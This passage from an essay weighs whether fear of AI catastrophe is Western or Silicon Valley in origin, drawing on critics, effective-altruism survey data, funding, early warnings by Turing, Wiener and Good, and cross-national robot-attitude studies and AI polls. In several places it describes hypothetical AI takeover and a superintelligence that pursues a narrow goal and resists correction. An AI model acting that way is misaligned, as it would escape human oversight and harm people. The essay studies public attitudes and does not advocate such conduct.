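Industry, rather than culture, may explain why Butler came first. People in many places have imagined tools rising against their owners, but the idea that machines might multiply and improve until nobody could stop them requires factories and a theory of evolution, and Britain had both early. Taylor quotes Benjamin Disraeli's 1844 novel *Coningsby*, which calls "machines making machines" the mystery of mysteries. If industry rather than scripture prompted the idea, it should have appeared next wherever engineers and factories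 did, and it did appear in Prague, Moscow, Kraków, Tokyo, Madras and Beijing. But books travelled along the same routes, so the pattern is equally consistent with the idea spreading through them.

This evidence weakens the distribution claim more, at least in the form that people outside the West find the fear alien. Tamil cinemagoers, Soviet magazine readers and a Turing Award winner in Beijing did not find it alien. Whether the fear is *mainly* Western depends on how many people hold it inside and outside the West, which novels and signatures don't measure.

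Dneprov and Lem count as non-Western only in the Cold War sense, which doesn't apply to Čapek because he wrote before the Iron Curtain existed. If the West means the historically Christian countries, all three writers are Western, and so are the strongest warnings in the table. The remaining entries are a Maya myth that describes no mechanism, a Tamil novel whose machine is on the side of good, and works by Chinese writers who had read Asimov and Clarke.

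## Fieldwork and community profile: is the fear a product of Silicon Valley?

The fear of AI catastrophe is about a century older than Silicon Valley, but Silicon Valley could still be why people hold the fear today. A few thousand people in and around the AI industry do much of the talking about extinction, and many of them share employers, friends and funders. Several critics think this social setting explains the fear.

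The American science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks technologists' fear of AI reflects how Silicon Valley does business. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts from an example Elon Musk gave to Vanity Fair, in which an AI keeps getting better at picking strawberries until it has covered the world in strawberry fields. Chiang thinks this sounds absurd to most people but plausible to technologists, because they work with companies that behave the same way. A start-up tries to grow exponentially and wipe out its competitors, and investors don't reward it for asking whether it should. In a phrase quoted by Salon (2017), Silicon Valley's capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Chiang thinks they are projecting onto AI a trait they would rather not notice in themselves, and he doesn't accuse them of lying.

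In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at most mental tasks, to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on language models, and Torres is a philosopher who used to belong to the circles the paper criticises. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements share members, donors and a hope that technology will produce better minds than ours. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres argue that eugenic attitudes survive in the effort to build AGI, and that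 its promoters use the language of safety to "evade accountability" for present harms.

Gebru and Torres mainly criticize the ambition to build AGI, not the fear of it. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces their paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* by asking what motivates companies to attempt AGI at all. A summary by Globaia adds that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. The ambition and the fear are connected, because someone who hopes for a galaxy full of superior minds has an extra reason to dread losing that future. But people can object to being killed without sharing that hope. Gebru and Torres also recommend building systems with defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety protocols, instead of one system that supposedly knows everything. People who fear extinction and want a ban on superintelligence could accept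 most of that.

Philip Ball explains the fear in terms of publicity. He argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so even a warning about the product makes them look like geniuses. He adds that the public already knows stories about intelligent machines, and that journalists and politicians are poorly equipped to question scientists. His example is a September 2026 interview on the BBC programme *Newsnight* with Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI. Hinton called Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent "not unreasonable", and the presenter was too stunned to do more than exclaim.

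Ball is right that she should have asked how anyone arrives at such a number, since building AI doesn't make a person good at forecasting. But Hinton is an odd spokesman for the industry, because he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Ball also says that the September warnings repeated what Bostrom, Hawking, Yudkowsky and Soares had been saying for years. None of those four worked for an AI company, so if the industry has imposed this story on everyone else, it first got the story from outsiders.

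Syed Mustafa Ali, a computing lecturer at Britain's Open University, focused on race in a 2019 paper on Geraci's work. In his account, European conquest after 1492 created a world order that ranked Europeans as fully human and everyone else below them. He argues that white people now experience challenges to their dominance as a threat to the world itself. Some respond by imagining enhanced humans or machines that rank above ordinary humans, which restores a hierarchy just as others are gaining equal status. Talk of existential risk then casts the same group as humanity's saviours. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, accepted that Geraci had missed the history and politics of race and colonialism.

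Ali claims only that white anxiety is one cause of these ideas. But he wants people to judge how plausible the danger is through politics rather than science or philosophy. That makes his theory very hard to refute, because nothing an AI system did could count against it. His description of the community as mostly white, male and Western is much easier to check.

### Who belongs to the community

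Nobody has counted the people who fear AI catastrophe. The best figures are for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and has supplied many AI safety researchers. *EA Survey 2024*, by Elsey and Moss, reports where the movement's members live. The same survey of 2,078 people also covered ethnicity and gender, while the figure for religion comes from the 2019 survey.

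| Characteristic | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Live in the United States | 34.4% |
| Live in the United Kingdom | 13.5% |
| Live elsewhere in Europe | 32% |
| Live in the rest of the world | 20% |
| Live in the San Francisco Bay Area | 5.7% |
| White | 75% |
| Asian | 10.3% |
| Men | 68.8% |
| Atheist, agnostic or non-religious (2019) | 86% |

The movement is clearly Western. Only about 7 per cent of respondents came from low- and middle-income countries, where most of the world's people live, and even the "rest of the world" category includes Canada and Australia. The movement is much less clearly Californian, since more respondents lived in London than in the Bay Area, and those in Britain gave AI risk a relatively higher priority than those in the United States did.

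Ali's description is therefore roughly right. But 75 per cent is lower than the white share of the population of England and Wales, which was about 82 per cent in the 2021 census. The movement is white largely because it is strongest in Europe and North America, so its ethnic make-up adds little evidence beyond its geography. The figure for religion makes it unlikely that many members learned in church to expect the end of the world, but it doesn't rule out an inherited Christian outlook.

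These numbers are imperfect evidence because the respondents were volunteers, and many effective altruists care more about malaria or factory farming than about AI. A few dozen people at the right companies and foundations in San Francisco could also have more influence than a thousand members elsewhere.

The AI safety field is small. A 2025 estimate put it at about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them in technical research, up from a total of 400 three years earlier. People in such a small field may well talk one another into a belief. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a meeting on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for the chance that humanity will be extinct or permanently disempowered by 2100.

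That figure is consistent with two explanations. People may have joined the community and absorbed its fear, or they may have become afraid first and then looked for others who took the danger seriously. Both explanations may be partly right. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to interview people before they joined and again some years later.

### Where the money comes from

Much of the money for work on AI risk comes from technology fortunes. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, according to Fortune's *Forget the naysayers robots pose no threat to humanity these experts say* (2015). Other large donors include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian who helped build Skype. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funded, committed $30 million to OpenAI in the hope of making it safer. This grant, motivated by fear of AI, helped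 one of the feared companies grow, which supports Ball's suspicion that alarm and promotion are hard to separate.

Donors can decide which researchers have jobs and which dangers get studied, and they may well have made extinction a more prominent subject. This doesn't show that they created the belief, since Tallinn, for one, has said that reading Yudkowsky persuaded him to give.

The hopeful vision of AI attracted powerful backers too, so if money from Silicon Valley discredits the fear of superintelligence, it also discredits the hope. Kurzweil spoke to the US Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill, and Geraci credits him and other advocates with persuading Congress to double its spending on that research. Google helped pay for Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded at a NASA research park in California. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate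 programme.

### Pittsburgh, Bangalore and Tokyo

In interviews at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute in Pittsburgh, Geraci found that many of the older staff knew Moravec and had read *Mind Children*. Quite a few of the graduate students knew its ideas from science fiction instead. Geraci later told AI and Faith, in *Professor Robert Geraci Discusses Epic and Alternative Life in AI*, that "serious" roboticists had largely ignored Moravec at first. The ideas seem to have been more popular among computer scientists. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, complained that books about the Singularity were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in an evangelical bookshop.

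Geraci then spent five months in 2012 and 2013 at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore and interviewed nearly 100 scientists and engineers to see how people in India received such ideas. Many began by telling him that religion and science were unrelated in India, but he found images of gods in laboratories and an annual festival, Ayudha Puja, at which scientific institutions honour their machines. In an article for the International Society for Science and Religion, he reports that most Indian scientists rejected the promise of living for ever as an uploaded mind, but that some younger people were curious about it. He warns against treating his interviews as the opinion of all Indians or all Hindus.

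In *A tale of two futures*, Geraci contrasts the ways Americans and Indians fit technology into history. American enthusiasts expect one final transformation into a world of machine intelligence. In India, he argues, people can see technology as helping to end the present Kali age and bring back the golden one.

Geraci's book *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Delhi in 2021, follows the American vision as it reaches India. According to Lokmat Times' *Rethinking India's global approach to AI* (2022), the vision has gained a foothold there, but Indian scientists and futurists have revised it, drawing on Hindu values. This is good evidence that the idea spread and that local culture changed it. But he mainly studied a hope of transcendence. An engineer in Bangalore could dismiss mind uploading and still worry about a machine that nobody can switch off, so his fieldwork provides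 little evidence of how Indians regard the risk argument.

For a smaller study in Tokyo, *Imagining Life with AI Robots*, a master's thesis at Aalborg University in Denmark, Klærke-Olesen, Laubjerg and Larsen (2018) interviewed developers and researchers at companies such as Sharp and at RIKEN, a national research institute. Headlines about Japan's "crazy" robots had made the three students curious. They found people who had thought seriously about robots as partners and gave their machines personalities, genders and a sense of humour. One manager at Sharp brought her own RoBoHon, a phone shaped like a small robot, and kept it within reach throughout the two-hour interview.

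Her affection for it is touching, but she led the team that developed it. People who choose to build companions are likely to be fond of them in any country, just as people who choose to work on AI safety are likely to be worried. A robot telephone is also far less capable than a superintelligence would be. A fairer comparison with California would require interviewing Japanese researchers who work on the most capable AI systems and asking them about losing control.

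### Warnings from before the industry

Three of the most important early warnings came from mathematicians in Britain and Massachusetts, before the name "Silicon Valley" appeared in print in 1971. These mathematicians had never been part of Silicon Valley's social world, which suggests that it did not produce the fear.

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, gave a lecture in Manchester in 1951 on machines that learn from experience. He thought that once such machines had started to think, they would soon surpass human abilities. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said, and referred his audience to Samuel Butler, a Victorian sheep farmer who had already raised the idea. Neither man was working in California. Turing's lecture came six years before Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism", and decades before there was a transhumanist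 movement.

Norbert Wiener, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained the mechanism more clearly in a 1960 article in Science. He argued that learning machines could develop strategies their programmers had not foreseen, and do so too quickly for anyone to follow. He warned that if people could not interfere with a machine once it was running, they needed to be sure that the purpose they had given it was the one they really wanted. He illustrated this with Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice and with "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Both examples came from European literature, but Wiener also discussed a program that had learned to play draughts better than the man who wrote it.

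Chiang's explanation fits Wiener especially badly. Wiener had no start-up whose behaviour he could project onto a machine, and he refused to help the American military with its missiles after the Second World War. In 1949 he warned the leader of the car workers' union that automation would destroy jobs.

I. J. Good broke German codes with Turing during the war. In his 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion, he called a machine cleverer than any person "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Geraci and Robinson note that Good advised readers to take science fiction seriously, which gives some support to the literary version of the claim. He was hopeful at the time and thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. In 1998 he wrote that he suspected "survival" should be "extinction".

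These three men were all Western, so their warnings don't weaken the broader claim about the West. After 2000, Yudkowsky and others, many of them in the Bay Area, turned scattered remarks like theirs into an organised cause with its own forums, institutes and donors. Silicon Valley may therefore explain much of why the fear became well known, although AI systems were also improving rapidly in those years, which would have attracted attention anyway.

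### Disagreement inside the industry

Many successful technologists have rejected the fear, although Chiang's and Ball's explanations suggest that they should find it natural or useful. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who was running a Silicon Valley laboratory for the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called talk of doomsday "pretty irresponsible". Four leading figures in robotics declined to be interviewed for Business Insider's *Scientists Are Afraid To Talk About The Robot Apocalypse*, and a fifth person explained that people in the field were afraid of losing credibility.

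Marc Andreessen is probably the best counterexample to Chiang. He co-founded Netscape, one of the first internet companies to grow at the speed Chiang describes, and now invests in others. If running fast-growing companies taught people to fear superintelligence, he should fear it too. Mudd explains in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* that Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* treats hesitation as the real danger, because slower progress means deaths that technology could have prevented. Mudd thinks Silicon Valley imagines its utopia in rich detail, with people curing diseases and settling other planets, while a loss of control over superintelligence remains abstract. Ball describes nearly the opposite, an industry that is good at frightening people.

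The companies' lobbying is harder to interpret. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. We might expect a company that believed its own warnings to welcome such a law. Ball could fairly reply that companies get good publicity from vague talk of extinction but not from a specific legal duty.

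That reply doesn't work for people who give up money or influence to oppose the companies, since they aren't helping to sell a chatbot. Jacob Coxon did so when he left Anthropic over its race with OpenAI. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the deep learning behind modern AI, published an appeal called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

Coxon's case is better evidence against a sales motive than against social influence. He had worked at both companies and said that many of his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone, so he may have picked up the fear from them. Bengio is less likely to have done so, because he is a university professor in Montreal. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio now warn of extinction, but LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, has called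 the idea that AI will take over the world preposterous. Three people are a tiny sample, but LeCun stayed longest with a Silicon Valley company and is the only one of them who isn't afraid.

### Companies as a precedent

Chiang's comparison may support the fear of AI catastrophe more than it undermines it. If he is right that companies already pursue narrow goals, grow as fast as they can and leave other people to bear the damage, then the pattern that technologists imagine in a superintelligence already exists, and they may have noticed a real danger by working close to an example of it.

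Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) makes a similar objection with an analogy to fusion power. Stars run on the same process that fusion power plants would, but nobody concludes that stars are the real power plants and that engineers will never build a fusion plant. Likewise, the resemblance between companies and a dangerous AI can't show that such an AI is impossible. Wiener had made the comparison in 1950, when he called corporations, armies and government offices "machines of flesh and blood". He thought they could go wrong as metal ones do, by giving useless answers to badly chosen questions.

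Leaded petrol is an example of what Chiang has in mind. American companies began selling it in the 1920s because lead made engines run better, and they kept selling it for decades despite doctors' warnings about lead poisoning. They were pursuing sales, not trying to poison children, and most of the harm to other people didn't appear in their accounts. In the risk argument, an AI would have the same combination of a narrow goal and indifference to everything else.

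The precedent is also somewhat reassuring, because governments did eventually ban leaded petrol. Companies depend on workers who can refuse or talk to the newspapers, on customers who can leave, and on courts that can break them up. The people in them also breathe the same air as everyone else. A superintelligence might not depend on people in any of these ways, so it would probably be harder to correct than companies have been.

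Chiang could answer that companies behave like this because capitalism rewards it, and that intelligence doesn't require it. A machine might have what he calls insight, the capacity to step back and ask whether covering the world in strawberries was a good idea. He has since offered an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang finds an intelligence explosion less plausible the more closely he examines its assumptions. If he is right, there is much less reason for the fear, whoever holds it.

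His criticism of capitalism would still matter even if he were wrong. The companies choosing a superintelligence's goals would be the same ones he accuses of ignoring the harm they do, and they would be choosing in a hurry, with competitors close behind. Coxon resigned over much the same complaint.

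## Experiments and polls on attitudes to robots and AI

Interviews with AI engineers can't show how common the fear is among everyone else. Psychologists and pollsters have questioned larger and more varied groups. Most of the psychologists asked about robots, and many compared Japan with a Western country to see whether the Japanese are as fond of robots as people say. The pollsters asked about AI in daily life, in as many as 30 countries at once. Far fewer have asked whether AI might wipe out humanity.

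### Two ways to measure an attitude

The usual questionnaire in these experiments is the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale (NARS), which Tatsuya Nomura and other researchers in Japan published in 2004. People rate their agreement with each of its 14 statements from 1 to 5. Six concern dealing with robots directly ("I would feel paranoid talking with a robot"), five concern robots' influence on society ("I am concerned that robots would be a bad influence on children"), and three concern robots and emotions ("I feel comforted being with robots that have emotions"). Researchers reverse the scores of positive statements like the last one, so a higher total means a more negative attitude.

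The scale has no statement about extinction. The closest is "Something bad might happen if robots developed into living beings", and someone could agree with that while imagining nothing worse than an injury to one person.

People answering a questionnaire may also not know their own feelings, or may give the answer they think others would approve of. The Implicit Association Test (IAT) is meant to avoid this problem by measuring how quickly people sort pictures or words instead of asking for their opinions. In one version that MacDorman and colleagues used, silhouettes of robots, people, weapons and harmless objects appear on a screen one at a time. In one round, the participant presses one key for a robot or a weapon and another key for a person or a harmless object. In a later round, robots and people swap keys, so robots now share a key with harmless objects. Someone who links robots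 with weapons should sort the pictures faster when the two share a key.

Researchers turn the difference in speed into a number called D. For a test that pairs robots and people with good and bad words, the calculation is:

D = (average time when "robot" and "good" share a key − average time when "robot" and "bad" share a key) ÷ standard deviation of all the times

If a participant averages 900 milliseconds in the robot-good rounds and 800 in the robot-bad rounds, with a standard deviation of 300, D is 100 ÷ 300, or about 0.33. By convention, a D of 0.15 is a slight preference for humans, 0.35 a moderate one and 0.65 a strong one.

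MacDorman and his co-authors warn against treating this number as a measure of what people believe. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* many times may link robots with guns very quickly without expecting a real robot to shoot anybody. The IAT is therefore a reasonable way to detect associations people have absorbed from their culture, but it doesn't reliably show whether they think a danger is real.

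### Comparing Japan with other countries

The early results contradicted the stereotype. In 2005 Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, in *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, gave the NARS to 24 Dutch people, 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands and 53 Japanese people, most of them students. The Japanese participants were more worried than the others about robots' influence on society, although the researchers had expected them to be especially positive. The groups did not differ significantly on the rest of the questionnaire. The samples were very small, and the Chinese participants may have picked up Dutch attitudes.

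Much the same team then surveyed 467 people from seven countries for *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007). They recruited about half of them at universities and the rest in online communities for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The Americans were the least negative about robots and the Mexicans the most, though only 21 Mexicans took part.

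The paper concludes that the Japanese are concerned about robots' effect on society, but its averages hardly support this. On that part of the scale the Japanese averaged 2.63 out of 5, less negative than the British (2.71), the Chinese (2.83) and the Germans (2.94). Japan had the most negative average only on the part about robots and emotions, where its gap with Germany was the only statistically significant one. The study is good evidence that the Japanese are not uniquely fond of robots, but it only weakly suggests that they are unusually worried.

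Fans of the robot dog Aibo also distort the comparison. They were much more positive about robots than the other participants, and they made up 63 per cent of the Americans but only 24 per cent of the Mexicans. The researchers allowed for this in their statistical tests, but the national averages still partly reflect each country's share of Aibo fans.

MacDorman and his co-authors emailed random samples of academic staff at Indiana University and Osaka University instead of recruiting from fan clubs. They got answers from 479 people in the United States and 237 in Japan. Since 95 per cent of the Japanese group were men, the fairest comparison is between the men in each country. Both groups said they preferred people to robots, the Japanese a little less strongly. The Japanese also reported feeling warmer towards robots, by about half a point on an 11-point scale.

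On the IAT with pleasant and unpleasant words, even that small gap disappeared. Men in both countries had the same moderate preference for humans, with a D of about 0.40. Both groups also linked weapons with robots more than with people, the Americans somewhat more strongly (0.23 against 0.15). Yet when asked directly, both groups said that people were more threatening than robots, and the Americans said so more firmly.

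The clearest result supporting the stereotype comes from the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire, a set of 30 statements about humanoid robots. In early 2014 Nomura and colleagues gave it to 100 people in Japan and 100 in Britain, all of whom had lived only in the country where they were born. Half were in their twenties and half in their fifties. The British felt clearly more negative about humanoid robots than the Japanese did.

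However, some of the statements behind that result have little to do with Frankenstein. People scored as more negative if they thought robots would take jobs or agreed that developers should compensate victims of accidents involving robots. British respondents with firm views on product liability would therefore score as slightly more afraid of robots.

The same survey directly tested the religious explanation. The researchers grouped three statements under the label "root anxiety", and two of them described developing humanoid robots as blasphemous. If a Christian taboo on making artificial people had survived in Britain, the British should have agreed with these statements more than the Japanese did. The British did not agree more, and people in both countries leaned towards disagreeing. Religious commitment was also not associated with more negative feelings in either country. The survey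 measured commitment crudely, with a single question, but a strong taboo should still have had some visible effect.

Later experiments used the IAT as well as the NARS. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022) recruited 669 Dutch and Japanese people online for two experiments, and 320 of them completed both tests. The IAT used photographs of human faces and of commercially available robots, some humanlike and some not. The faces were of the participants' own nationality in one experiment and of the other nationality in the second, in case people preferred familiar faces.

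The paper reports that the Japanese were more positive than the Dutch on the questionnaire, but this is true only of parts of it. The overall difference was borderline in one experiment (p = 0.051) and weaker in the other (p = 0.086), where the average totals were almost identical. (A p-value of 0.05 means that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about one time in twenty.) The parts also differed between experiments, with the Japanese more positive about robots and emotions in one and about dealing with robots directly in the other. On the IAT, both nationalities slightly preferred humans, with no significant difference between them.

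Fewer than half of the Japanese recruits finished the study, compared with 56 per cent of the Dutch. If the people who dropped out were the least interested in robots, the remaining Japanese would look friendlier to robots than the original group.

People's behaviour may reveal more than either test. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), people in Japan and the United States played economic games with human and AI partners. The Americans took advantage of a cooperative AI more readily than of a cooperative person, while the Japanese treated the two about equally. This fits the idea of a robot-friendly Japan better than most of the questionnaire results do. But people can treat an AI fairly and still worry about what it will do when it is cleverer than they are.

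### Why the experiments conflict

The studies' results probably differ mainly because of who took part. The participants included Dutch students, Aibo fans, professors in Osaka and people paid a couple of euros to fill in online surveys, and none of these groups represents a whole country. Comparing American Aibo fans with Japanese pensioners, for example, would suggest that Americans like robots more than Japanese people do.

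People may also picture different things when asked about a "robot". Bartneck and colleagues gave the university participants no definition, so one person may have answered about a factory arm and another about Astro Boy. Their answers could then differ even if they held the same views about both.

Researchers often point out that people in Japan see more robots, in real life and in the media, to explain both why the Japanese like robots and why they worry about them. Familiarity could make people either comfortable with robots or aware of their shortcomings, so it isn't much help as an explanation. The evidence on familiarity is also mixed. People who had played with an Aibo were more positive than those who hadn't, but MacDorman and his co-authors found that people who knew something about robots felt less warmly towards them than people who knew nothing.

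Rating scales also make countries harder to compare, because Japanese respondents choose the middle of a scale more often than Americans do. A cautious answer can look like a lukewarm attitude, and a small difference between countries may reflect how people fill in forms. The IAT avoids this problem, which may partly explain why it has produced smaller national differences.

The literature has become hard to follow even for specialists. In their introduction, Diana and colleagues cite one study as showing that the Japanese worry more than the Dutch about robots' social impact, and some paragraphs later they cite it as showing the opposite.

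Most of the differences are small, so nationality predicts little about whether a person likes robots. In Diana's first experiment, nationality accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in overall questionnaire scores. Even in Nomura's survey, where the gap between Britain and Japan was clear, it accounted for only about 11 per cent of the variation in negative feelings.

### Polls about AI in daily life

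Opinion polls have much better samples than the experiments. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey of more than 33,000 adults in 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. People said whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the percentages for ten countries.

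| Country | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 49 | 14 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 |

These figures give the distribution claim some support. In the 13 countries surveyed in Europe, North America and Australia, the median share of people who were mainly concerned was 39 per cent. In the nine countries in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, the median was 26 per cent, and the highest share was 32 per cent, in Indonesia. On average, people in Western countries do worry more about AI in general.

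But the gap between Italy and Germany is almost as large as the gap between the United States and Japan, and no religious or literary theory explains why Germans are so much calmer than Italians. Japan's figures are within two percentage points of Germany's in every column, and Shinto can't explain the German result. Brazil also has one of the most worried populations in the survey, so anyone defending the contrast between Western and non-Western attitudes would have to count it as Western.

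Low concern can also mean that people haven't heard much about AI. Only 14 per cent of Indians said they had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 47 per cent of Americans. About a quarter of Indians gave no answer to the question about concern. People in the richer of the 25 countries had heard much more. But awareness can't be the whole explanation, because the Japanese had heard the most (53 per cent said "a lot") and were still less worried than most Europeans.

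Another possible explanation is trust in government. In India, 89 per cent of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In Greece, where people were far more worried about AI, only 22 per cent did. Poushter and colleagues found that people who were enthusiastic about AI also tended to trust their country more to regulate it, though this doesn't show which attitude came first. Still, a Greek who distrusts the authorities has an ordinary political reason for concern, which doesn't depend on Christian ideas about the apocalypse.

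Changes over time are harder for a cultural theory to explain. SSRS's *Young adults concerned about AI* reports Pew figures for June 2026 showing that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 per cent in 2021. The Bible's influence on Americans did not grow noticeably in those five years, and *Frankenstein* was already two centuries old. But AI itself changed, and so did the amount of news about it. Culture may still affect how people react to that news, but it can't by itself explain a rise of 15 points.

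### Japan's mixed answers and Asia's divisions

Japanese respondents appear more pessimistic in another series of polls, in which the market research company Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether they agree with statements about AI products and services. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan*, published in March 2026, argues from the 2024 results that Japanese opinion is closer to that of several Western countries than to the optimism found elsewhere in Asia. Japanese respondents had little confidence that AI would improve their lives or their society.

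The article suggests three causes: a bleak economic outlook, low trust in government and business, and little experience of using AI. In an OECD comparison, only about 19 per cent of Japanese employees used AI at work, compared with 30 to 55 per cent in other countries with comparable data. All three causes are plausible, and none is peculiar to Japan. If they are right, a change in the economy could alter Japanese attitudes much faster than a change in religion could.

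However, Japanese respondents may be reserved or uninterested rather than especially pessimistic about AI. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports the 2025 Ipsos results for eight statements about AI, which cover understanding, trust, excitement and nervousness. Japan has some of the lowest rates of agreement throughout, with hopeful and anxious statements alike.

Japanese respondents sound more hopeful when asked about AI's benefits. *How People Deal with the Advancement of Digitalization* (Kobayashi and Murata, 2025) reports a survey by the research institute of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. Nearly 60 per cent of respondents agreed that AI has many benefits for human life. They most often expected it to be useful in disaster prevention, followed by nursing care and healthcare. But nearly half were worried about machines taking over people's jobs, and 70 per cent were uncomfortable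 that they couldn't check whether AI-generated information was accurate.

These answers are consistent with one another, since a person can want AI to warn them of earthquakes but not want it to take their job or invent news. But the answers don't fit the account in *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (Frimpong, 2024), which describes Japan as welcoming AI because robots are part of its culture, and as having little fear for jobs. That review drew on earlier literature rather than a new survey, which can allow a stereotype to persist despite evidence against it.

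Attitudes in the rest of Asia are just as varied. In Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026*, 83 per cent of respondents in China said that AI products and services excited them, along with 76 per cent in Indonesia and 74 per cent in South Korea. In Singapore, only 61 per cent were excited and 58 per cent were nervous. In India, 79 per cent were excited and 63 per cent were nervous, so at least 42 per cent must have been both.

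Indian nervousness about AI is also fairly new. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses the previous year's Ipsos data, found that it rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest increase in any country surveyed. Excitement rose by only two points. An explanation of Indian attitudes based on Hindu ideas about time would not account for such a large rise in nervousness in one year.

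Pew and Ipsos can give very different impressions of the same country because they offer respondents different answer options. In South Korea, Ipsos found 74 per cent excited in 2026, while Pew found 22 per cent more excited than concerned in 2025. Most of this gap probably comes from people with mixed feelings, whom Ipsos counts as excited and Pew counts among the 61 per cent who were equally excited and concerned. Ipsos also interviews mainly online, so its respondents in poorer countries tend to be more urban and better educated than the general population.

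### Robots, products and extinction

People who call the fear of AI catastrophe Western often cite evidence about one attitude to support a claim about another. Liking robots, being excited by AI products and thinking that AI could cause human extinction are separate attitudes, and a person can hold any combination of them. A nurse in Osaka may love her hospital's robot seal and have no opinion about superintelligence. Evan Hubinger works for a company that sells AI, yet he fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Someone else may hate self-service checkouts and think that talk of extinction is nonsense.

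In Nomura's survey, Japanese people in their twenties who expected more good from humanoid robots also had *more* negative feelings about them. This makes sense if people who believe a technology will be powerful expect it to bring both large benefits and large harms. The argument for AI risk also links the two, because a machine has to be very capable to be either a great benefit or a danger to everyone.

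Nomura's questionnaire also included a statement about losing control: "I feel that in the future, society will be dominated by humanoid robots." The answers were about equally related to people's hopes, their negative feelings and their sense that such robots are blasphemous, so the researchers left the statement out of all their scores. The finding that the British are more negative than the Japanese therefore doesn't include answers to the statement closest to the fear of AI catastrophe.

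National figures are just as easy to misread. Excitement about AI products was higher in China than in the other Asian countries above, in the same year that the party journal Qiushi published its warning. The excited consumers and the worried theorists were mostly different people, but their views were compatible. Polls on excitement about AI products can predict who will buy a chatbot subscription, but they are weak evidence of who would accept the argument for AI risk after hearing it.

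### Polls about extinction and loss of control

Polls that ask directly about catastrophe show that most people in the West think of other dangers before AI. In YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, people chose the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. In each country, between 9 and 16 per cent included robots or AI, while between 53 and 65 per cent included nuclear war. Western culture therefore does not seem to have taught most people to expect destruction by their own machines.

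The figure somewhat understates the worry because it leaves out anyone who ranked AI fourth, after nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic, even if they thought the danger was serious. YouGov also asked only in Western countries, so the result can't show whether people elsewhere worry less.

There is little comparable data from Western and non-Western countries. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database that groups poll questions by subject, lists only five questions from two countries on whether people see AI as an extinction risk, and 12 from ten countries on superintelligence and loss of control. Agreement averages about 28 per cent for the extinction questions and 62 per cent for those on loss of control. These averages combine different wordings and countries, so they can't be used to rank countries. They do suggest that many more people worry about losing control of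 AI than expect it to kill everyone, so a poll about extinction alone will miss part of the fear.

The broadest recent evidence is a poll by the British research company Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Germany as well as Japan, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Vietnam. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third of respondents ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The most common fears included unemployment, misuse by bad actors and loss of human control over advanced AI. Many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

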